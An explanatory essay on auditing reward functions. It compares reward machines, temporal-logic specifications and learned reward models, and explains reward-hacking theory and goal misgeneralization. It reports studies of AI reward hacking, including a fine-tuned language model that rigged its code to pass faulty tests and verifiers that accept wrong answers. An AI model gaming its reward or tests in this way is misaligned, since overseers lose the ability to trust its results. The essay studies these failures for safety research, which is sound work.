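# Are symbolic reward specifications easier to audit than learned reward models?

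## What it takes to audit a reward

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. An agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) acts in an environment, and a reward function gives a number to each step or outcome of its behaviour. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions, so that behaviour with a high total reward becomes more likely. In the basic setting, the reward is the agent's only information about what its designers intended, so a mistake in the reward tends to become a mistake in the behaviour. Someone therefore has to check the reward before anyone relies on the result. This check is an audit, and the person or team responsible for it is the overseer.

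Designers can write a reward down as an automaton, a logical formula or a program, or they can train a neural network to reproduce people's judgements of good and bad behaviour. An overseer can read a written reward, but whether that makes it easier to audit than a learned one depends on what the audit has to establish.

### Reward, return and the coffee task

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small task that illustrates the vocabulary. A robot moves one square at a time through an office floor laid out as a grid. It must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any of the fragile decorations, which we will take to be plants. The reward is 1 when the coffee arrives with every plant intact and 0 otherwise, and hitting a plant ends the attempt. Researchers still use this task as a running example, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning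 and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

Reward arrives step by step, and what counts is the total. The usual total is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that delivers the coffee on its eighth step earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48, and a robot that delivers on its twelfth step earns 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. Discounting thus puts a price on delay. Because chance can enter through the environment or the policy, comparisons use the expected return of a policy π, written J(π).

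Designers' intent is their ranking of behaviours, from those they would welcome to those they would reject. Theorists represent this ranking as a "true" reward. Nobody normally has the true reward in usable form, so training uses a stand-in called the proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "misspecification" for any case where the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's ordering. It counts rewards from human feedback, AI judges and coded checkers such as software tests all as imperfect proxies. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

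The intended behavior in the grid can be stated in one sentence, but in a real office it would also have to cover spilled coffee, people in the corridor and the colleague who asked for tea.

### Written rewards and learned rewards

A symbolic reward specification is a reward written in a language with fixed meaning. For the coffee task, it could be an automaton that tracks whether the robot has picked up the coffee and then reached the office, a formula of temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what is "always" or "eventually" true), or ten lines of code. An overseer can find the clause about plants, or notice that there isn't one. Two people who apply the rules of the language to the same sequence of events will get the same number. However, a separate component, the labelling function, detects events such as the robot standing on a plant, and the reward can be wrong if the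 labelling function makes a mistake.

A reward model is a neural network trained on human or AI judgements to output a reward. For the coffee task, people might watch pairs of recordings and mark the better one. Nobody has to list in advance what matters, because viewers who dislike seeing a fern knocked over will mark that recording down without needing a rule about ferns. The trained model is a large collection of numerical weights with no readable rules, so an overseer finds out what it rewards mainly by feeding it behaviours and looking at the scores.

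### Legibility, loopholes and fidelity

An audit has to determine whether a reward is safe to train on, and three properties affect that judgement. The first is legibility, which is how well an overseer can tell from the reward what behaviour it will favour. The second is how easily an overseer can find loopholes by reading the reward, trying cases or using machine search. A loophole is a behaviour that the reward scores highly but the designers would reject. The third is fidelity, which is how closely the reward's ranking of behaviours matches the designers' intent.

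A reward can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the rule "1 when the coffee reaches the office" is unambiguous but omits the plants. A robot that ploughs through them and arrives in eight steps therefore earns 0.48, while one that walks around them and arrives in twelve earns 0.31. An overseer who already knows that plants matter will easily see the loophole, but one who checks only that the rule is clear and works as written will miss it.

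A reward model can rank nearly every recorded delivery exactly as the designers would, giving it excellent fidelity on those recordings, and still have almost no legibility. It may also give a high score to something that no recording contained, such as the prompt delivery of an empty cup. A reward can be searched for loopholes even if it is hard to read. Few people could follow a two-thousand-line reward program, but a computer can run it on millions of routes and list the suspicious ones.

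Fidelity is usually the hardest of the three to measure because the true reward is unavailable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where it is known. Language models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can find every minimal set of features that suffices for each decision and score any explanation exactly. The researchers then degraded this exact reward in several ways and measured each version's selection error, which is the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations of unequal quality higher, with ties counted as half an error.

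A reward that checks only the final decision is about as easy to read as a reward can be, but its selection error was 0.504, no better than chance. A proxy that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision had an error of 0.208, because it did not penalize explanations for including irrelevant features. The case most like the coffee rule without plants was a copy of the access program with one rule missing. Dropping the most important rule changed the decision for about 10% of all inputs, and an auditor without the complete program could not have noticed. In later training runs, distortions that preserved the reward's ranking did no harm, which supports judging fidelity by ranking rather than by exact values. These results come from one narrow family of tasks and fairly small models, but they show that an overseer can measure fidelity before training wherever a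 trustworthy reference exists.

### When a proxy is hackable

Could a careful designer write a proxy so good that no audit is necessary? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned a version of this question into mathematics. Take an environment, a set of policies, and two reward functions R₁ and R₂ with expected returns J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

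J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let R₁ be the proxy reward and R₂ the intended reward. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the intended return, and unhackable if no such policies exist. The coffee rule without plants is hackable because switching from the careful robot to the trampling one raises the proxy return from 0.31 to 0.48 and lowers the intended return from 0.31 to 0. Removing the discount would not fix this. Both robots would then earn 1 under the proxy, but a careful robot that gets lost one time in ten would earn 0.9 and still rank below the trampling one.

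*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the same definition to language models trained with a verifier, which marks answers right or wrong. The proxy return is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and the true return is the probability that the answer is correct. Because the verifier can accept wrong answers, the proxy return can rise while the true return falls.

A reward can omit something that matters and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless in this example if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room included.

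That leniency disappears once the agent may choose actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all such stochastic policies only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that can remember what they did earlier:

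1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns climb steadily from bottom to top.
3. Any other policy π therefore ties with this mixture at some value λ = α under R₁, and at some value λ = β under R₂.
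4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. Hence α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Policies that respond only to the current situation need a more geometrical proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the result again and explains it geometrically. Some small change to a policy will raise one return and lower the other unless the direction of fastest improvement is the same for both rewards at every policy. Considering only good policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

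In these proofs a reward is a table of numbers, one for each combination of situation and action, so the results apply whether the numbers came from a formula, a program or a neural network. The coffee reward also fits such a table, once the description of the situation includes whether the robot has already picked up the coffee. The only non-trivial proxy that is safe across all policies is one that ranks them exactly as the designers would, and an audit has to find out whether a given proxy does so. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that narrow task rewards of the sort people write by hand are hackable with respect to the broader values that the task leaves out.

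### What the theorem leaves open

The answer changes when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. This result offers a designer little reassurance, because it guarantees only that some safe simplification exists, not that the designer's own is safe. The policies a neural network can represent are also much closer to a continuum than to a short list.

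Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the two disagree only about behaviour that training would never reach. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. Doing so would score badly on dishes and very well on human values, but this disagreement is not a practical concern.

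A reward that can be hacked will not always be hacked in practice. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) sampled many small artificial environments with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxies increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return fell from an earlier peak. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often hacking occurs in real projects. The team also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall but loses 10 to 44% of the reward on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a family of methods that control optimisation strength with a single parameter. Under general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as that parameter increases.

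Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further and replace the definition. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that of the base policy. Suppose the base policy is a robot that keeps to the corridors and rarely meets a plant. The coffee rule without plants is then a reasonable proxy until training leads the robot to take the short cut. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty for straying from the base policy gives a guaranteed lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. Their account covers both hand-written and learned proxies. To use any of these results, an auditor has to know what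 the reward is and also how hard and how far training will push the policy.

### A sound reward can still produce a bad policy

Auditing a reward shows which behaviours would score well, but finding out what a particular agent does after training requires auditing its policy. Suppose the coffee reward includes the plants and the labelling function never errs, but every plant in the training office stands by a window. A robot that learns to avoid windows earns as much there as one that learns to avoid plants. In a new office with plants along the corridor, the robot that avoids windows walks into the plants, even though the reward was correct.

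*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies failures in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields protected it but gave no reward. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not. Both agents had the same reward function, so inspecting it could not have revealed the difference between them.

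The standard example of an ambiguous training signal is a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level instead, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a system that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the human engineer would say. Both predictions fit the training data perfectly, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

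Training history matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then tested the agents on 276 pairings of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second reward did not depend on, so an overseer who audited only the latest reward would miss them.

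*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gives a clearer case in a language model, though it used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, coding problems with one faulty test each and told it to pass the tests whatever it took. They kept only the honest solutions, all of which a perfect reward would have approved, and trained the model on them without that instruction. The model then rigged its code to fit faulty tests more often than before, apparently because the reasoning in the examples still focused on passing tests. The researchers doubt that this explains hacking in frontier models.

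## Rewards written as automata and temporal logic

The coffee task has so far been an English sentence with a number attached, but training needs a version that a computer can evaluate at every step. Researchers have mostly written such versions as automata or temporal logic formulas. An automaton tracks progress through the task and gives rewards along the way. A temporal logic formula describes which sequences of events count as success, and software then converts it into rewards. This conversion can change which behaviour scores best, so someone who reads only the formula may misjudge what the reward favours.

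### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and pays out reward as it moves between its states. The simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use in their examples has four parts:

- a finite set of states, with a starting state u₀ and some terminal states that end the attempt;
- a set of symbols, each standing for an event that is either happening or not, such as *coffee*, *office* and *plant*;
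- a transition function, which takes the current state and the symbols that are true now and gives the next state;
- a reward function, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The labelling function lists which symbols are true at each step. For the coffee task, the machine needs only two working states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "carrying coffee". In either state, *plant* ends the attempt with reward 0. In u₀, *coffee* without *plant* moves the machine to u₁ with reward 0. In u₁, *office* without *plant* ends the attempt with reward 1. Anything else leaves the state unchanged and gives reward 0.

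Suppose the robot passes through the office on its way to the coffee and then comes back:

| Step | Symbols true | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | *office* | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | *coffee* | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | *office* | u₁ | end | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot had hit a plant at step 5, the attempt would have ended there with no reward.

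Entering the office earns 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 6, so the reward depends on what happened earlier. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. Adding the machine's state to the description of the situation makes the reward Markov. The office in Krug and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) has 165 positions, so a policy for the coffee machine would choose actions for 330 combinations of position and machine state.

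A machine this small is about as easy to read as a reward can be. Two working states and three symbols give 2 × 2³ = 16 cases, and an overseer can go through all of them in a few minutes. Ten symbols would give 2,048 cases, so designers write rules on the arrows between states instead of listing every case.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines to speed up learning. They argued that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see its structure. In one of their methods, the agent learns from each step as if the machine had been in each of its states, so a robot that wanders into the office without coffee still learns the way there. Another method splits the task into stages and learns each separately. It can settle on a worse policy, because the robot hurries to the nearest coffee station even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.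 Two agents trained on the same reward machine can therefore behave differently.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for verifying computer systems. A formula describes an entire infinite sequence of steps, and any given sequence either satisfies it or violates it. The basic ingredients are symbols like those of a reward machine, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and four temporal operators:

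- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- ψ U φ: φ is true now or at some later step, and ψ is true at every step before that ("until").

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives short formulas for three standard control problems. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G *up*, driving a car to the top of a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G *up*. The order of the operators matters, because F G *up* requires the pendulum to eventually stay up for good, whereas G F *up* requires only that it keep returning to the top.

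The coffee task becomes

F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) ∧ G ¬*plant*.

The robot gets coffee at some step, reaches the office at that step or later, and never hits a plant. The six-step trace satisfies the first two conditions, since *coffee* holds at step 4 and *office* at step 6. It satisfies the third as long as the robot keeps avoiding plants at every later step.

Moving one pair of brackets gives F *coffee* ∧ F *office* ∧ G ¬*plant*, which looks nearly the same but requires visits to the coffee machine and the office in either order. The first four steps of the trace already meet both requirements, so a robot could visit the office empty-handed, walk to the coffee machine and stay there. Each clause is true of the intended behaviour, so an overseer who checks the clauses one at a time will miss this loophole. Only experiments with people can show how often readers notice it.

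Even the correct formula differs from the reward machine. The machine stops at the delivery, so a robot that knocks over a fern on the way back has already collected its reward. G ¬*plant* has no end, so the same robot violates the formula. A formula that matches the machine, on a floor where no square holds both the coffee and the office, is

¬*plant* U (*coffee* ∧ (¬*plant* U (*office* ∧ ¬*plant*))).

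It is harder to read and probably not what the owner of the ferns wanted. Writing the task in two notations reveals a question about intent that the English sentence left open.

### From formula to automaton

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence, but an agent learns from reward at each step. Most methods therefore convert the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, and attach rewards to the combination, as Shao (2025) describes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*.

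Each state of the automaton represents what remains to be done. In the first state, the whole coffee formula is outstanding. In the second, the robot has coffee, and F *office* ∧ G ¬*plant* remains. In the third, it has then reached the office, and only G ¬*plant* remains. In the fourth, it has hit a plant, and no continuation can satisfy the formula. Events move the automaton from one state to another.

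Because the sequence never ends, the automaton cannot accept it by stopping in a final state. A Büchi automaton marks certain transitions as accepting, and it accepts a sequence if it can take accepting transitions infinitely often. In the coffee automaton, the accepting transition is the loop at "only G ¬*plant* remains". The sets of sequences that Büchi automata can recognise are called the ω-regular languages. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards using these languages as objectives for tasks that never finish. The ω-regular languages include everything LTL can express, and more. For example, a two-state automaton can check that "the light is on at every second step", but no LTL formula can express this.

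Some formulas need an automaton that guesses. For F G *up*, the guess is the moment from which the pendulum will never fall again, and no finite observation can confirm it. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses automata with a single guess of this kind and no choices after it, and the agent's policy makes that guess. An overseer who reads the compiled automaton therefore has to understand a step that corresponds to nothing in the formula or in the world.

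The automaton can also be far larger than the formula. Suppose a robot has to collect n different items in any order, a task written as F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ. Each new item adds one short clause to the formula, but the automaton needs a separate state for each set of items the robot might have collected so far, which makes 2ⁿ states. Ten items need 1,024 states and twenty need more than a million. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

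The tasks in published experiments are usually much smaller. Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 problems, and 19 of the automata had five states or fewer. The largest had 25 states, though its task can be stated in one sentence: collect three types of coupon while incurring at most one of two types of penalty. The environment had only 36 states.

LTL formulas are occasionally unwieldy. Yang and colleagues point out that LTL has no numbers, so "*a* holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, whereas a program could express it in one line with a counter. For most tasks, though, an overseer would rather read the formula than the automaton and rely on the conversion software to preserve the meaning. This reliance is reasonable for the step from formula to automaton, because that conversion has an exact definition of correctness, but the step from automaton to reward is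 less dependable.

### Scores for how well a formula holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies similar operators to measurements such as distance and speed, and attaches time limits to them. Let d be the robot's distance in metres from the nearest plant and e its distance from the desk. The formula

G[0,60] (d > 0.5) ∧ F[0,60] (e < 1)

requires the robot to stay more than half a metre from every plant for 60 seconds and to come within a metre of the desk at some point in that time.

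Besides a yes or no, STL gives a robustness score, the margin by which a recording satisfies or violates the formula. The score of d > 0.5 at one moment is d − 0.5, and the score of e < 1 is 1 − e. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. The result is positive if the recording satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A robot that comes no closer than 0.8 metres to a plant and gets within 0.2 metres of the desk has margins of 0.3 and 0.8, so it scores 0.3.

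Graded scores help an agent learn, because a small violation scores higher than a large one. They also reward things that the formula does not mention. Suppose a second robot takes a wide, safe route half the time and scores 0.9, and the other half passes 0.4 metres from a plant and scores −0.1. Its average is 0.4, which is higher than the 0.3 of the robot that never breaks the rule. The scores also depend on units. If the formula combined a distance with a speed, the designer would have to decide how many centimetres of clearance are worth one centimetre per second, and the formula's logic would not show that decision.

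### When the reward departs from the formula

A similar reversal can occur with the simplest reward anyone could attach to an LTL formula, 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Take a discount factor of 0.95 and two policies for the coffee robot. The careful one always succeeds, at step 20. The hasty one cuts between the plants, succeeds at step 2 in 60% of attempts and fails in the rest. Their expected returns are

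careful: 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38
hasty: 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

The careful policy is better according to the formula, with a success probability of 1 against 0.6 for the hasty policy, but the hasty policy earns considerably more reward. An overseer could confirm that the formula captures the designers' intent, check the automaton and the labelling function, and still approve a reward that favours the hasty policy.

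Raising the discount factor γ above about 0.972 puts the careful policy ahead again in this case. At 0.99, its return is 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the hasty policy. But if the careful route takes 60 steps, its return at 0.99 is only 0.55, and the hasty policy leads again. Whether a discount factor is safe therefore depends on how long success takes in the environment, which the formula does not specify.

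A better conversion cannot always avoid this problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows the possible situations, actions and labels, but not the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to another. The conversion must therefore ensure that, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the formula. The paper shows that for some LTL formulas, no reward machine with discounted reward can do this if the environment stays unmodified.

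Dropping the discount helps, but not always. If the reward is the long-run average per step and the robot receives 1 at every step after a successful delivery, the careful policy averages 1 and the hasty one 0.6, as they should. For recurring tasks, though, a simple average can favor the less reliable policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making an accepting transition at every step and a 50% chance of never making one. If each accepting transition earns 1, the reliable policy averages 0.1 and the risky one 0.5.

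Hahn and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier conversion. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues had built rewards from a different kind of automaton, and claimed that with suitable settings the best policy would satisfy the formula with certainty whenever any policy could. Hahn and colleagues gave a counterexample with four cells, in which the agent must end up staying permanently in either of two kinds of cell and avoid a third kind. It can always do this by moving once and then staying put. But the earlier method makes the designer choose between two reward functions, each of which steers the agent towards only one kind of cell. If the first move is equally likely to lead to either kind, the resulting policy succeeds only two times in three. Specialists made this error, and someone reading only the formula would not have found it because it was in the rewards.

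Hahn and colleagues' own conversion is faithful, and it works as follows:

1. Combine the environment with the automaton, so that each situation includes the automaton's state.
2. Add an extra situation t that the agent can never leave. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, send it to t with probability 1 − ζ and let it carry on with probability ζ, where ζ is a number slightly below 1.
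3. Pay reward only for being in t.

An agent that keeps making accepting transitions forever reaches t with probability 1, while one that makes only k of them reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, that probability is 0.18 when ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 when ζ = 0.9999, so an agent that succeeds only temporarily has almost no chance of reaching t once ζ is close enough to 1. The team proved that every environment has a threshold for ζ above which the policy most likely to reach t is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

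The proof also shows that ζ is high enough whenever (1 − ζ) × f < δ, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions any policy makes before settling into a permanent pattern, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in principle, but in practice ζ can still need to be high. On a 41-state test problem, the learning algorithm rated a route that was bound to fail as highly as the correct one until ζ came close to 1.

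A faithful reward can also be slow to learn from. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that under this conversion rewards arrive very late on average, so training needs long episodes. Their remedy is equivalent to a discounted reward with an unusual discount. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) instead converts any ω-regular objective into a reward machine whose long-run average preserves the best policies. The limit that Alur and colleagues proved does not apply, because it concerns discounted reward. However, the long-run average ignores delay, so a delivery at step 20 counts the same as one at step 20 million. Shao judged in 2025 that existing methods with guarantees of this kind were still impractical, because nobody knew how to choose the key settings and training took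 too many samples.

Toro Icarte and colleagues speed up learning by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to each situation, s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after. An earlier theorem guarantees that additions of this form leave the set of best policies unchanged, so an overseer who recognises the form can ignore the addition when asking which policy is best.

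To audit the reward, an overseer therefore needs the formula, the conversion method, its settings and some knowledge of how long success takes. Alur and colleagues mention that the formula still has the advantage of being an independent standard, so an overseer can test the finished policy against it even if the reward used in training was distorted.

### What training can guarantee

Even if a reward is perfectly faithful, designers may have no guarantee that training will find a nearly optimal policy. Yang and colleagues studied the usual form of this guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy within ε of the best possible success probability. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of situations and actions. They proved that an LTL formula allows this guarantee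 in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a sequence satisfies it.

Their explanation uses an agent with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. The other leads to a dead end with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The agent does not know which is which, and until one of them has worked it can only guess. After N presses, the chance that it has seen either button work is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Whatever N the designers choose, some value of p makes this chance negligible. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

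N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is certain to be enough. When the team ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because discounting shrinks the value of late rewards, which also distorted the ranking earlier. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.001, the correct button leads to the goal so late that pressing it is worth only about 0.02. An agent that chooses the wrong button is therefore within 0.05 of optimal and meets the guarantee, even though it fails completely by the formula. The designer has to choose between an objective that means what it appears to mean and one that an algorithm can provably learn.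 Alur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the same time, showing that no algorithm has such a guarantee for "always avoid" or "eventually reach" objectives, and that no conversion of these objectives into discounted reward ensures that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

The coffee formula is not finitary, because the F parts set no deadline and the G part never ends. Requiring delivery within 60 steps, with no broken plants during those steps, would make it finitary and is often closer to what people want. Yang and colleagues list other options, such as assuming a known minimum for the transition probabilities, or accepting whatever accuracy the algorithm can certify in the time available. The second option can produce an uninformative certificate, because a guarantee that the policy is within 1 of the best success probability is true of every policy.

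### Tasks that no reward of a given kind can express

An overseer may also have to check whether the notation can express the intended task. If it cannot, the designer will have specified a similar task instead.

Markov rewards are the most limited in what they can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward gives exactly those policies the highest value. No such reward exists for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A smaller case shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, has two actions in each, and should choose action 1 in exactly one of the rooms. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total discounted reward it collects in the first room by always choosing action 1 or action 2 there, and b₁ and b₂ the same for the second room. The acceptable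 policies have values a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the unacceptable ones a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so if the acceptable policies share the highest possible value, the unacceptable ones must have it too.

Such cases also arise in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. Their polynomial-time algorithm takes a finite environment and a task and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. This check is useful but requires a complete description of the environment. There may also be no single reward that suits several environments, even if each has a suitable reward of its own.

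*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits depend on a fixed description of the situation, and that one of the counterexamples requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a place neither ever visits. Adding memory to the description removes many of the obstacles. A reward machine can express "always move in the same direction" with a starting state and one state for each direction, by penalizing any change of direction.

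Li, Klassen and colleagues note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) that reward machines cover regular expressions and the version of LTL for finite sequences. But a machine with finitely many states can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. A reward machine can express "Return as many cups as you took" if the robot can carry at most five, since six states are enough to keep count, but no reward machine can express it if the number of cups has no upper limit.

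### Machines with more memory

Several extensions lift these restrictions, but each makes some part of the audit harder. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, so that a machine can reward an agent for visiting one place exactly as often as another. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory in which only the most recent entry is accessible. In their main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes the moves in reverse order on the way out.

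Four states are enough for this task, and the diagram is still readable. But the reader can no longer understand the machine from its current state alone, because the next reward also depends on the stack. With four directions and one move per step, there are 4²⁰ possible stacks of height 20, about a trillion. A machine with counters can handle the same task, but it has to encode the path as a base-4 number, and few overseers would recognise "retrace your steps" in that arithmetic.

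The same growth makes training harder. In the experiments, an agent that saw only the top of the stack solved mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares, while one that saw the whole stack solved only the 5 by 5 maze. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether seeing the top few entries is enough to act optimally. The test compares values across all possible stacks, so in practice someone has to cap the stack's height first.

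The extensions also limit what software can check. For an ordinary reward machine, software can determine whether any sequence of events ever earns the reward, and whether one machine rewards only behaviour that another also rewards. The second check helps an overseer compare a revised reward with a trusted one. With a stack, only the first question remains decidable. With two or more counters, a machine is as powerful as a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can answer even the first question in every case. Limiting the length of an episode leaves a finite number of cases to check, but there may be far too many to search.

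Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have finite memory, like ordinary reward machines, but use different conditions on their transitions. In an ordinary machine, a transition depends on a symbol such as *office*, which a hand-built labelling function has to supply. In a symbolic reward machine, it depends directly on the raw measurements, through conditions such as 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ 2 ≤ y ≤ 3. The overseer can see exactly where the office begins and ends, but needs a floor plan to understand the rule and can't spot a wrong coordinate just by reading it.

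This extension restricts the conditions designers can write so that software can still check them. Krug and Neider require a logic in which software can always decide whether any input satisfies a condition. They use linear arithmetic, which allows sums and comparisons but no products of variables. Software can then check that no two conditions leading from a state to different next states are ever true together, and that at least one condition is true for every possible input. A circular safety zone around a plant needs squared distances, so the designer would have to approximate it with a polygon or use a logic that takes more computation to check.

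Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, come closest to ordinary programming. They build rewards from a language that was designed to monitor running software and can store values for later use. After each event, the monitor returns one of four verdicts: true, false, or "currently true" or "currently false" if later events could still change the result. A separate component converts the verdict and the monitor's state into a number, so an overseer can't determine the reward from the specification alone.

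Donnelly and colleagues argue that their notation is more readable because it defines events separately from the task, but one of their own examples shows that readers still need to take care. A robot moves some distance in some direction. If it moved north, it must next move south by the same distance; otherwise it must move north by that distance. "Otherwise" includes east and west, so a robot that goes three squares east must then go three squares north, though a reader could easily take the rule to mean "go back the way you came".

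Stored values can also give the monitor infinitely many states, so a search that visits them one by one may never finish. An overseer then has to rely on reading the specification and running it on selected cases, much as with any other program.

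## Rewards written as program code

Many designers skip automata and temporal logic and write the reward in an ordinary programming language. These programmatic rewards can express anything that the most expressive reward machines can, and software is equally limited in what it can check about them.

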